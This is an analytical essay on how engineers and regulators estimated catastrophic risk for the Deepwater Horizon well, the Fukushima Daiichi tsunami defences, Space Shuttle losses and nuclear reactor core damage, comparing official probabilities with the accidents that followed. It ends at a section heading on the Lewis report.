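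The last safeguard was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency. The preventer failed to stop the flow. In the exploration plan, BP had promised blowout prevention equipment that met federal rules, but gave no estimate of how often such equipment works. The Commission could not say why the preventer had failed, because investigators were still examining it when the Commission reported.

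Four safeguards in a row can make a disaster look almost impossible. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each fails on one well in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together on one well in 10,000. But a crew that believes the cement has passed its test has less reason to watch for gas, and if it notices the gas late, the blowout preventer has to close on a well that is already flowing. If the crew's failure rate rises to one in two and the preventer's to one in five, all four safeguards fail together on one well in 1,000.

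The laboratory tests at Macondo correctly showed that the cement was unstable, and the pressure readings correctly showed that it had not sealed the well. More testing would therefore not have been enough unless a bad result obliged someone to stop work. The Journalist's Resource reports that MMS's successor agency reached a similar conclusion in September 2011, naming the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause, along with BP's decisions to save money or time without considering what might go wrong.

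### Was "unlikely" wrong?

BP could have made a rough estimate from the past record of blowouts. CBS News' *BP Didn't Plan for Major Oil Spill* cites a 2007 MMS study that counted 39 blowouts in the Gulf between 1992 and 2006, or 2.6 a year. Cementing was a factor in 18 of them. At an illustrative 1,000 wells a year, the risk of a blowout would be about 1 in 385 per well. The risk of a huge spill would be lower still, since MMS found that most losses of well control lasted only half a day.

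On these figures, BP was right that a major spill from this particular well was unlikely, and one blowout does not prove otherwise. But "unlikely" can describe a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, which require very different precautions. The risk also adds up across wells. If each well had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic spill, and companies drilled 1,000 wells a year in the Gulf, the chance of at least one such spill within a decade would be 63%. The regulator should therefore expect a spill in that time, even though each company could truthfully call one at its own well unlikely.

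After the accident, a BP spokesman told the Associated Press that it was "clearly unprecedented" and that BP had not had a blowout at that depth before. But the lack of earlier such blowouts was weak evidence that the risk was low, as the Shuttle's 24 safe flights had been.

### What the injury rate measured

BP had a series of serious accidents during a decade when its own figures seemed to show it was a safe company. Its sustainability review for 2009 reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. The National Commission recounts the accidents in *Lessons Learned*. In 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three potentially life-threatening accidents within two weeks. In 2003, a gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform and flooded it with methane, which did not ignite. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a year later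 its pipelines in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil.

The Commission explains the contrast by distinguishing occupational safety, which covers slips, sprains and similar accidents, from process safety, which covers the design, maintenance and control of hazardous equipment. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board had found that BP's management measured and rewarded occupational safety rather than process safety. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker told BP in 2007 that its managers had failed to distinguish between the two.

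A company can reduce slips and sprains with handrails, gloves and reminders, but these don't affect whether cement seals a well. Injuries are common enough to show yearly trends, while blowouts are so rare that a careless operator can go many years without one. BP's reportedly excellent drilling record in the Gulf before 2010 was therefore little evidence that its blowout risk was low.

A count of spills can mislead in the same way. MMS found that 94% of spills in the Gulf were smaller than one barrel and together made up 5% of the oil spilled. A company with that pattern could prevent 75% of its spills, all of them tiny, and reduce the volume of oil spilled by less than 5%.

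### One well or the whole industry

BP's own investigation looked narrowly at what went wrong on the rig. Richard Sears, the Commission's chief scientific adviser, said that BP seemed to think the accident happened at 9:49 p.m. on 20 April, but that in some ways the blowout began when BP designed the well in early 2009. The Commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, investigated the well separately. beSpacific's *Chief Counsel's Report* carries a statement on his findings that blames "management failures, not mechanical failings".

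The National Commission concluded that the mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry. It pointed out that two of the three companies involved worked for many other companies. Transocean was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, and Halliburton had contributed to most of the world's deepwater wells. Halliburton had also cemented the Montara well off Australia, where a cement seal failed in August 2009 and oil leaked for more than two months. But the Australian inquiry declined to criticize Halliburton because the well's operator had been in charge of the cementing.

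The rules are better evidence for the Commission's view than the companies' records. No operator had to run a negative pressure test, and MMS's exclusion covered exploration plans throughout the central and western Gulf, no matter who submitted them. The mistakes of three companies at one well are weak evidence of how other operators behave, and BP's earlier accidents may only show that BP was worse than its competitors.

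Regulators later required the kind of estimate that BP had been allowed to omit. When the oil company LLOG planned a new well in the same block, it had to state how long a worst-case blowout would last and how much oil it would release. According to E&P, LLOG estimated 109 days and 2.23 million barrels.

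## Fukushima and the height of the expected tsunami

Between 1966 and 2009, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated how high a tsunami could rise at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, with results ranging from 3.1 to 15.7 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's north-east coast sent a 13.1-metre tsunami into the plant, and three of its six reactors melted down. An inquiry appointed by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, reported that about 150,000 people had to leave their homes (*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012).

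### The official estimates

TEPCO based its first estimate on a single tsunami, which crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. At Onahama, a port 50 km south of the site, the water rose to 3.122 metres above the local reference level, and TEPCO used that height in its 1966 permit application. The company put the plant's seawater pumps at 4 metres and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres.

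*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a study by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, criticizes this use of history. The records covered only a few hundred years, while a nuclear plant should allow for extreme events that might occur only once in 10,000 years. They included no large earthquake off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, the deep-sea boundary where one of the earth's plates slides under another. TEPCO's figure was safe only if that part of the trench could not produce a large earthquake, but it might simply not have produced one recently.

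In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Analysts took earthquakes from the historical record, varied details such as their position and angle, and calculated the resulting waves. TEPCO ran 145 of these simulations. The highest wave, 5.7 metres, came from a slightly stronger version of an earthquake off Fukushima in 1938. In 2009 newer data on the seabed and tides increased the figure to 6.1 metres. TEPCO responded to these estimates by raising its seawater pumps, or at least their motors, but neither estimate included a great earthquake in the trench opposite the plant.

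The same method worked much better at Onagawa, a nuclear plant about 120 km to the north. It predicted a tsunami height of 13.6 metres there, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres. Onagawa's coast had a record of very large tsunamis, partly because its narrow inlets amplify waves. The method's accuracy therefore depended on the local historical record, which happened to include few large tsunamis at Fukushima.

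### The calculation of 15.7 metres

In 2002, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had issued a forecast that did not depend on this local history. According to the forecast, an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including opposite Fukushima. TEPCO left the forecast out of its official estimates but tested it in an internal calculation in 2008. Because the forecast did not specify how the seabed would move, TEPCO applied a model of an 1896 earthquake, which had caused a 38-metre tsunami further north, to the sea off Fukushima.

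The calculated tsunami reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the reactors and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres. A tsunami of this height could flood the ground on which the reactor buildings stood.

TEPCO also tried a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, which geologists had reconstructed from deposits in the soil. The model gave a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, enough to cover the pumps but not the ground around the buildings. Along the coast, two boreholes north of the site contained deposits from the tsunami, but three to the south did not. TEPCO concluded that the model needed more fieldwork.

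| Estimate | Highest water | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as measured at Onahama |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Civil engineers' method, historical earthquakes |
| 2008, internal | 15.7 m | Government forecast of an earthquake in the trench |
| 2008–09, internal | 9.2 m | Tsunami of 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Civil engineers' method, newer seabed and tide data |
| March 2011, actual | 13.1 m (flood level 15.5 m) | |

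TEPCO's 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the actual flood level of 15.5 metres partly by coincidence. TEPCO had assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, the size of the 1896 earthquake, but the 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which releases about eleven times as much energy. Several sets of waves also arrived at the plant almost together in 2011 and reinforced one another, which nobody had anticipated. The 2008 calculation gave no more than 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4. It was still right about the most important point, that water could reach the level of the buildings.

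The calculation led to no changes at the plant. A year later TEPCO updated its official estimate to 6.1 metres. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), never formally reviewed that estimate or the one from 2002. The legal design basis was still 3.122 metres on the day of the tsunami.

### One worst wave, or a probability for every height

The civil engineers' method identifies the highest wave that a chosen set of earthquakes could cause, and the builders then protect the plant against that wave. The method is simple and easy to check, but it doesn't estimate how likely a higher wave is. Leaving an earthquake out of the set amounts to assuming that it has no chance of happening.

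A probabilistic analysis estimates the yearly probability of waves above each height. The result is a "hazard curve", which might show, for example, that waves exceed 4 metres once in 100 years on average and 8 metres once in 5,000. The designer still has to decide how rare a flood the plant should survive, but the analysis makes that choice explicit. Where experts disagree, analysts can use a "logic tree", in which they give each hypothesis a weight and average the results accordingly.

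TEPCO tried probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis in a study it presented at a nuclear engineering conference in July 2006. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* warned that a tsunami might exceed a plant's design height. According to the IAEA, the study put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. TEPCO called the work a "trial analysis" of a method still under development and did not treat the result as the real frequency of such waves.

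*Lessons from Fukushima*, a report by the campaign group Greenpeace International, gives a more worrying result. It says that TEPCO's team found a 10% chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years, or about 1 in 475 per year. This may come from the same research, though the report dates the findings to 2007, and both results could be points on one hazard curve. If the Greenpeace figure is right, TEPCO had evidence of a substantial chance that a tsunami would exceed its official estimate, then 5.7 metres, during the life of a plant.

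The result for 10 metres depends heavily on how much weight the analysts give to an earthquake in the trench opposite the plant. Suppose they give a 10% weight to the view that such earthquakes are possible and cause waves above 10 metres once in 1,000 years, and 90% to the view that such waves come once in a million years. The average frequency is about once in 10,000 years, and nearly all of it comes from the view they think is probably wrong. To get down to once in 100,000 years, they would have to be about 99% sure that this view was wrong.

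### How one flood disabled the backups

The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its emergency diesel generators started automatically. The tsunami peaked about 50 minutes later. Water flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and the switchgear that distributed electricity around the plant. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power. Unit 3 kept its batteries for more than a day, and one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived.

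A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and without electricity the operators struggled to cool the fuel or read their instruments. Extra generators are little help when one flood can reach all of them (a common-cause failure), and even a dry generator is useless if its switchgear floods. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the diesel generators and the switchgear were all inside or close to the plant's buildings.

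Flooding also leaves less room for error than shaking does. At three of the reactors, the earthquake was stronger in one direction than TEPCO's revised design allowed for, yet the IAEA concluded that it did not seriously harm plant safety, though the Diet commission had suspected that it damaged Unit 1. Engineers had built in generous margins against shaking. In a flood, water that rises slightly above the level of a doorway can ruin the equipment behind it. The earthquake had also lowered the ground at the plant by about 0.66 metres before the water arrived.

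The National Diet of Japan's commission also found that NISA had let nuclear operators leave a total loss of power out of their planning, reasoning that it was unlikely and that they had other safeguards. NISA then had the operators draft the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the documents, and treated this as evidence of collusion between the regulator and the companies.

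### The argument over foreseeability

The commission called the accident "clearly 'manmade'" and said all its direct causes were foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. They had also known that a wave higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor's core.

It also accused TEPCO of using probability selectively. TEPCO cited the low probability of a large tsunami as a reason to do nothing, but when others proposed basing safety on probabilities, it objected that the method was too uncertain. Either position might be reasonable alone, but holding both meant that no probability, high or low, could have led TEPCO to act.

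TEPCO argued in its defence that the figure of 15.7 metres rested on an unsettled hypothesis. The historical record contained no earthquake of around magnitude 8 in the trench off Fukushima, and Japanese seismologists did not consider one above magnitude 9 credible anywhere along the trench. In 2007 the government's Central Disaster Management Council had decided not to plan for the earthquake in the 2002 forecast, because it was unclear whether planners could assume a source where no earthquake had occurred. Other power companies also used the civil engineers' method. In 2009 the companies asked the society to review which earthquakes the method should include, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection.

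This defence is stronger than it looks in hindsight, because TEPCO's official estimate agreed with the standard method and with the government's disaster planners. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016) acknowledged that its 2002 method was the basis for the plant's assumptions and that its members had been criticised for it. But the defence explains TEPCO's doubts about the forecast better than its decision to take no precautions while it investigated. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, argue that the hazard analysis had grossly underestimated the size of earthquake that could strike the region.

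Another company, the owner of the Tokai Daini nuclear plant, did act on an estimate from outside the civil engineers' standard method. That method had given a tsunami height of 4.88 metres at the plant. In 2007 the government of Ibaraki, the prefecture south of Fukushima, published a scenario that implied 5.72 metres, and the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. In 2011 the tsunami there reached 5.4 metres, above the old estimate and below the new one. TEPCO faced a much larger and more expensive change, because its internal calculation exceeded its official estimate by about 10 metres.

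### What the courts decided

Courts have considered the executives' responsibility in two cases. One was a criminal prosecution for negligence over the deaths of 44 people, most of them sick or elderly evacuees. The other was a lawsuit in which shareholders sought damages for TEPCO from four former executives.

| Court | Case | Outcome | Was the tsunami foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019 | Criminal | Acquitted three executives | No |
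| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Shareholders | Ordered four executives to pay 13 trillion yen (about $90 billion) | Yes, enough to require action |
| Tokyo High Court, 2023 | Criminal | Upheld the acquittals | No |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Criminal | Made the acquittals of two executives final | No |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Shareholders | Overturned the order to pay | No |

The 2022 judgment is the exception. The judges said the executives "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety" and had put off decisions about a possible tsunami, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* reports that the court held the executives could have prevented the disaster with due care.

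The Supreme Court agreed with the lower criminal courts that the accident was unpredictable, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died before the ruling. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that three months later, in the shareholders' case, the Tokyo High Court similarly found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of the size that struck, in a decision that centred on management's failure to act on the 2002 forecast.

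These rulings do not show that TEPCO's estimates were sound, because the judges were deciding whether particular people were to blame for failing to prevent the disaster. An engineer choosing where to put a generator needs much less certainty, since even a 1% chance of a flood during the plant's life may justify moving the generator. The Diet commission applied a standard closer to the engineer's, arguing that managers should prepare for a risk they cannot rule out even before scientists have settled the details.

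Evacuees have also sued the state and TEPCO. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine of these cases, leaving in place rulings that TEPCO must pay damages but the government need not, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026). In September an Osaka court again cleared the state, reasoning that regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident, according to 张's Xinhua report, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026).

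That argument is about prevention rather than foresight, and it is more convincing for some precautions than for others. A sea wall designed from the 2008 calculation might have been highest at the ends of the site and too low in front of the reactors. But the shareholders had argued for measures such as an emergency power source on higher ground, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). If TEPCO had put generators and switchgear well above the site, their survival would not have depended on whether the tsunami reached 9 metres or 15.

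## Shuttle risk estimates from Challenger to Columbia, recalculated afterwards

The Shuttle flew for another 25 years after Challenger, so analysts could repeatedly estimate its risk and compare their estimates with its flight record. NASA launched 135 missions in all and lost two Shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Its managers were far less confident after the first loss. Ten years after Challenger, Bryan O'Connor, the director of Shuttle operations, called flying it "a high-risk operation" in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

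### The estimates after 1986

The first major estimate after Challenger again concerned the launch of Galileo and its plutonium. Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor, put the chance of an accident at 1 in 78. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that this was a median, and that it covered only the ascent because the study was about the danger to the plutonium. The risk of a whole mission, including the return to Earth, had to be higher.

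Two partial PRAs followed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list their estimates as 1 in 131 in 1985 and 1 in 234 in 1998. The 1985 date is almost certainly a misprint for 1995. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a 1995 study as the first attempt to cover every phase of a mission, and give its result as a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. The geometric mean of those two figures is almost exactly 1 in 131.

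The 1995 analysts had limited resources, so they omitted several components that they assumed added negligible risk. They also left out some external hazards, such as tiny meteoroids hitting parts of the Shuttle other than its heat-shield tiles. In NASA's 2009 probabilistic risk assessment, meteoroids and orbiting debris were the largest single risk, at 1 in 277 per mission.

NASA's risk estimates rose after Columbia, although the Shuttle had not become more dangerous. A spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that they had gone up "because we have a better understanding" of the craft. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) gives a risk of 1 in 67 for the version NASA presented in 2006 and 1 in 85 for the 2009 version, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Both results are above the range of 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 that Benjamin and colleagues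 give for the full probabilistic risk assessments.

| Estimate | Date | Scope | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights at this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 78 | Late 1980s | Ascent only | 52% |
| 1 in 131 | 1995 | All phases, some parts and hazards left out | 28% |
| 1 in 234 | 1998 | Partial | 11% |
| 1 in 67 | 2006 | Lift-off to landing | 60% |
| 1 in 85 | 2009 | Lift-off to landing, including docking | 47% |

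Two losses in 135 flights do not rule out any of these estimates. By contrast, at the managers' old figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Even the lowest estimate, 1 in 234, fits the record better than the table suggests, because it applies to the Shuttle as repaired after Challenger. NASA flew 110 missions after those repairs and lost one Shuttle. At 1 in 234, the chance of at least one loss in that many flights is 38%.

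Hamlin and colleagues write that their result "highly agrees with flight history", since two losses in the first 129 flights is about 1 in 65. This agreement is weak evidence for the model because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built it. They also compared an estimate for the improved Shuttle of 2009 with an average over all its earlier versions, some of which NASA later judged to be nearly ten times as dangerous.

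### The first flights, recalculated in 2011

That judgment comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). Teri Hamlin, an analyst at Johnson Space Center, adapted the latest PRA to match the Shuttle's design at important points in its history, starting with the first flight in 1981. She therefore assessed the old hardware using what NASA had learned in 30 years.

The results for the first flights differ slightly between editions. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a February 2011 newspaper report on an internal NASA edition. That edition gives a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the Challenger disaster. A chart from Hamlin's conference paper of that September, reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight and then 1 in 10. In both editions,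 the early risk is about ten times the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and about 10,000 times the managers' figure.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps. Engineers often expect a new machine to become a little safer with each flight as they find and fix its faults, but the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the largest dangers. The risk fell by about 40% after Challenger and was down to 1 in 90 by 2011.

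The risk also rose at times. In the late 1990s NASA changed the gas it used to make the insulating foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank, to reduce its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. More foam then came off and hit the Shuttle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%. NASA's follow-up paper, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists other causes of increased risk, including the decision to disable the ejection seats and an unintended effect of a main-engine upgrade.

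A recalculation like this can show which dangers the earlier estimates missed, but it measures the size of those dangers less reliably. To test how much the result for the first flight depended on hindsight, Benjamin replaced the risks from booster failure and debris, which had caused the two accidents, with the much lower values for the Shuttle in its final years. The total fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so about 70% of the calculated risk came from the two dangers that everyone knew about by 2011. If something else had destroyed a Shuttle, analysts would probably have given that danger more weight, and the model may be missing serious faults that were never detected.

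The flight record provides a rough check. If the internal edition is right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, and a 25% chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. The early record fits a risk of 1 in 25 per flight better, though NASA may well have been lucky.

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for a figure as high as 1 in 10, which no one seems to have proposed before Challenger. But the range safety officer had put the risk at about 1 in 100 before the accident, based on the record of earlier rockets. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also cite a statistical analysis in which Kaplan showed that the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk than NASA assumed.

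The excuse is weaker for the PRAs of the 1990s, whose analysts had Challenger and many more flights to learn from. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out that the failure probabilities in those PRAs were still many times lower than Hamlin's. They blame this largely on analysts who modelled hardware failures and paid too little attention to human error.

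### Foam strikes before Columbia

The danger that destroyed Columbia, foam breaking off the external tank, had been visible since the orbiter's first flight. The tank held extremely cold fuel, and NASA covered it in foam to prevent ice from forming, breaking off and hitting the Shuttle. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, and they required the heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped from just over an inch.

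On the first Shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles on Columbia's underside that NASA had to replace more than 300. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the Shuttle on every mission. In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis and left 707 marks. The commander thought that the heat of re-entry might have burned through the skin without the thick aluminium plate behind the missing tile. But the Shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA's staff came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

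The largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the Shuttle joined the tank. NASA had pictures clear enough to check this ramp on 72 flights up to and including Columbia's last, and the ramp had lost foam on seven of them, or about 10%. NASA had missed two of those seven until the board made it recheck the pictures. The ramp's foam still contained the old gas, so the change that raised Hamlin's estimate by 80% does not explain why the foam came off.

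In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam from the ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. At the review for the next launch, the tank project's manager argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the rule of three, a risk as high as 1 in 37 per flight is consistent with 112 flights without such damage. Only three of the flights he counted had a known loss of foam from the ramp, far too few to show that such losses were harmless.

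NASA's safety office told the same review that there was a 99% probability that the ramps would not shed foam on the next flight, though NASA had not fixed the problem. The board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The office had used only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of before October, which excluded three earlier losses. It had also treated the right ramp as being as likely to shed foam as the left, though the right ramp had never been seen to lose any. The office probably got its answer by counting one loss from 122 ramps, two on each flight, which gives 99.2%. At the board's rate of about 10% per flight, the chance that the left ramp would shed foam at least once in the next two flights was nearly 20%.

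### The tile study of 1990

NASA also had a much more careful analysis of the heat shield. After Challenger, it asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study some part of the Shuttle. According to Stanford News, she avoided the O-rings because she expected NASA to work on them exhaustively, and chose the tiles to "try to get the next one". She and her student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

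They broke the accident into four steps. A tile comes off because debris hits it or its glue is weak, neighbouring tiles follow, hot gas burns through the exposed skin, and the heat destroys a system the Shuttle needs to survive. By estimating the probability of each step, they put the risk of losing a Shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk.

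In a later article, *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck attributed about 85% of the tile risk to 15% of the tiles. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest places. They advised NASA to inspect the glue under the critical tiles and to strengthen the insulation on the tank and boosters so that it would not break off and hit them. They calculated that such improvements could cut the tile risk by about 70%.

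They were right to worry about the tank's insulation, but their figure did not cover the Columbia accident, which is often taken as proof that they were right. The foam broke a panel on the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon rather than tile. They estimated the risk from debris alone at about 1 in 2,500 per mission, which implies only a 4% chance of such a loss in the Shuttle's first 113 flights. NASA's 2006 probabilistic risk assessment, which covered debris damage to the whole heat shield, put that risk at 1 in 250.

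NASA acted on part of the advice. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at Kennedy Space Center specially tested zones of tiles. Strengthening the foam was harder to arrange because Kennedy looked after the tiles, while a different NASA centre, Marshall, managed the tank. NASA praised the study two years later, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never made full use of it.

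### The assessment during Columbia's last flight

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off, foam from the left bipod ramp hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch film found the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take.

Some managers had made up their minds before anyone had analysed the strike. On the afternoon of 17 January, a technical manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, wrote that the RCC was "extremely resilient" and that the piece did not look big enough to be a serious threat. Shuttle managers agreed that engineers did not need to work on the problem over the weekend.

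The belief that RCC was tough had some basis, since tests later showed that the panels resisted impacts much better than their design specification required, according to the board's findings as published by Spaceflight Now. But the specification required almost no impact resistance, so exceeding it was weak evidence that a panel could survive a large piece of foam.

Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team then tried to estimate the damage with a model called Crater, which they used far outside the range of impacts on which it had been tested. A formula fitted to small pieces of debris still gives an answer for a large one, but without tests on large pieces nobody can tell how wrong that answer might be. NASA and Thiokol had faced a similar problem with cold O-rings. The board found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield.

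Pictures could have made up for the model's weakness. NASA engineers and managers asked for them three times, but the programme's managers declined to obtain any. The board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. In 1988, Mission Control had told the crew of Atlantis to inspect their damaged tiles with a camera on the Shuttle's robotic arm, but Columbia was flying without an arm.

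Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, re-examined the argument NASA had accepted for flying after the October foam strike and wrote on 21 January that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". According to the board, most of her questions about the foam concerned whether it would delay the next launch. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

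Some managers assumed that nothing could be done for the crew even if they found damage. The board disagreed, and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. Pictures were worth taking even if a hole in the wing seemed unlikely, because they would have required few resources and a Shuttle and seven lives were at risk.

NASA later began routinely inspecting shuttles in orbit and prepared for repairs and crew rescue. By 2009 its estimate of the risk from launch debris had fallen from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues credited half of that reduction to these precautions and half to measures that kept more of the foam on the tank.

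## Predicted and counted reactor core damage

The world's nuclear power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 21,000 years, which allows a more demanding test of a calculated risk than the Shuttle's 135 flights. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that damage a reactor's fuel core per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In 1975 an American team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Cores have since melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima (2011).

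### Guesses of one in a million

For 25 years, American nuclear officials had hoped that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), written by the regulator's historian, traces the figure to 1950, when a safety committee feared explosions at the government's own reactors. The committee wrote that proof of a one-in-a-million probability would dispel its concerns, but nobody could supply it. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of that accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

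In the 1960s the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident from operating records. With so few records, the contractor could only show that the rate was no higher than one in 500 years of reactor operation. This was an upper limit, like the 1 in 8 calculated from the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, and would permit two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

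Multiplying the failure rates of separate subsystems could produce very low risk estimates. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 claim by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. This calculation is valid only if the three fail independently. General Electric later put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called this nonsense and complained of "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds of the same failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A shared manufacturing defect could disable every shutdown relay at once, as had already happened at a reactor in West Germany.

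### How the study reached 1 in 20,000

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk properly. Several AEC leaders hoped the result would reassure the public. Commissioner James Ramey said he was against the proposed casualty estimates if they showed even one death. Rasmussen won him over in May 1973 with a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, before doing much of the detailed analysis.

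The NRC's finished *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. (The NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator that January.) Rasmussen's team considered two main ways fuel could melt. A break or leak could drain the cooling water, or the systems that remove leftover heat could fail after some other event, such as a power cut, forced the reactor to shut down. The team drew an event tree for each starting event and fault trees for the safety systems, using data on pumps, valves and pipes and estimates of how often operators and maintenance staff make mistakes. They added up the probabilities of all the paths that ended in a melted core and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

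The study drew attention to small leaks, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Small leaks can pose the greater risk if they happen often enough. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, a small leak occurs once in 1,000, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Large breaks would then melt a core once in a million reactor-years, and small leaks once in 100,000.

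Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 had put the overall probability at 1 in 17,000, nearly 60 times his rough figure of one in a million from the year before. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered only accidents with serious health effects. But Wellock writes that the draft ended regulators' fascination with one in a million. The study's sponsors had expected a more reassuring number, which is some evidence that they did not dictate the result.

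Rasmussen's team thought their probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about 5, which gives a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 for a core melt. They conceded that they could not prove they had considered every accident, but thought it "unlikely that an accident was overlooked which would significantly change the overall risk". They covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then in commercial use in the United States. They also warned against multiplying the result by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in the year 2000, because they expected newer plants to be safer.

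### The Lewis report and the industry's reply

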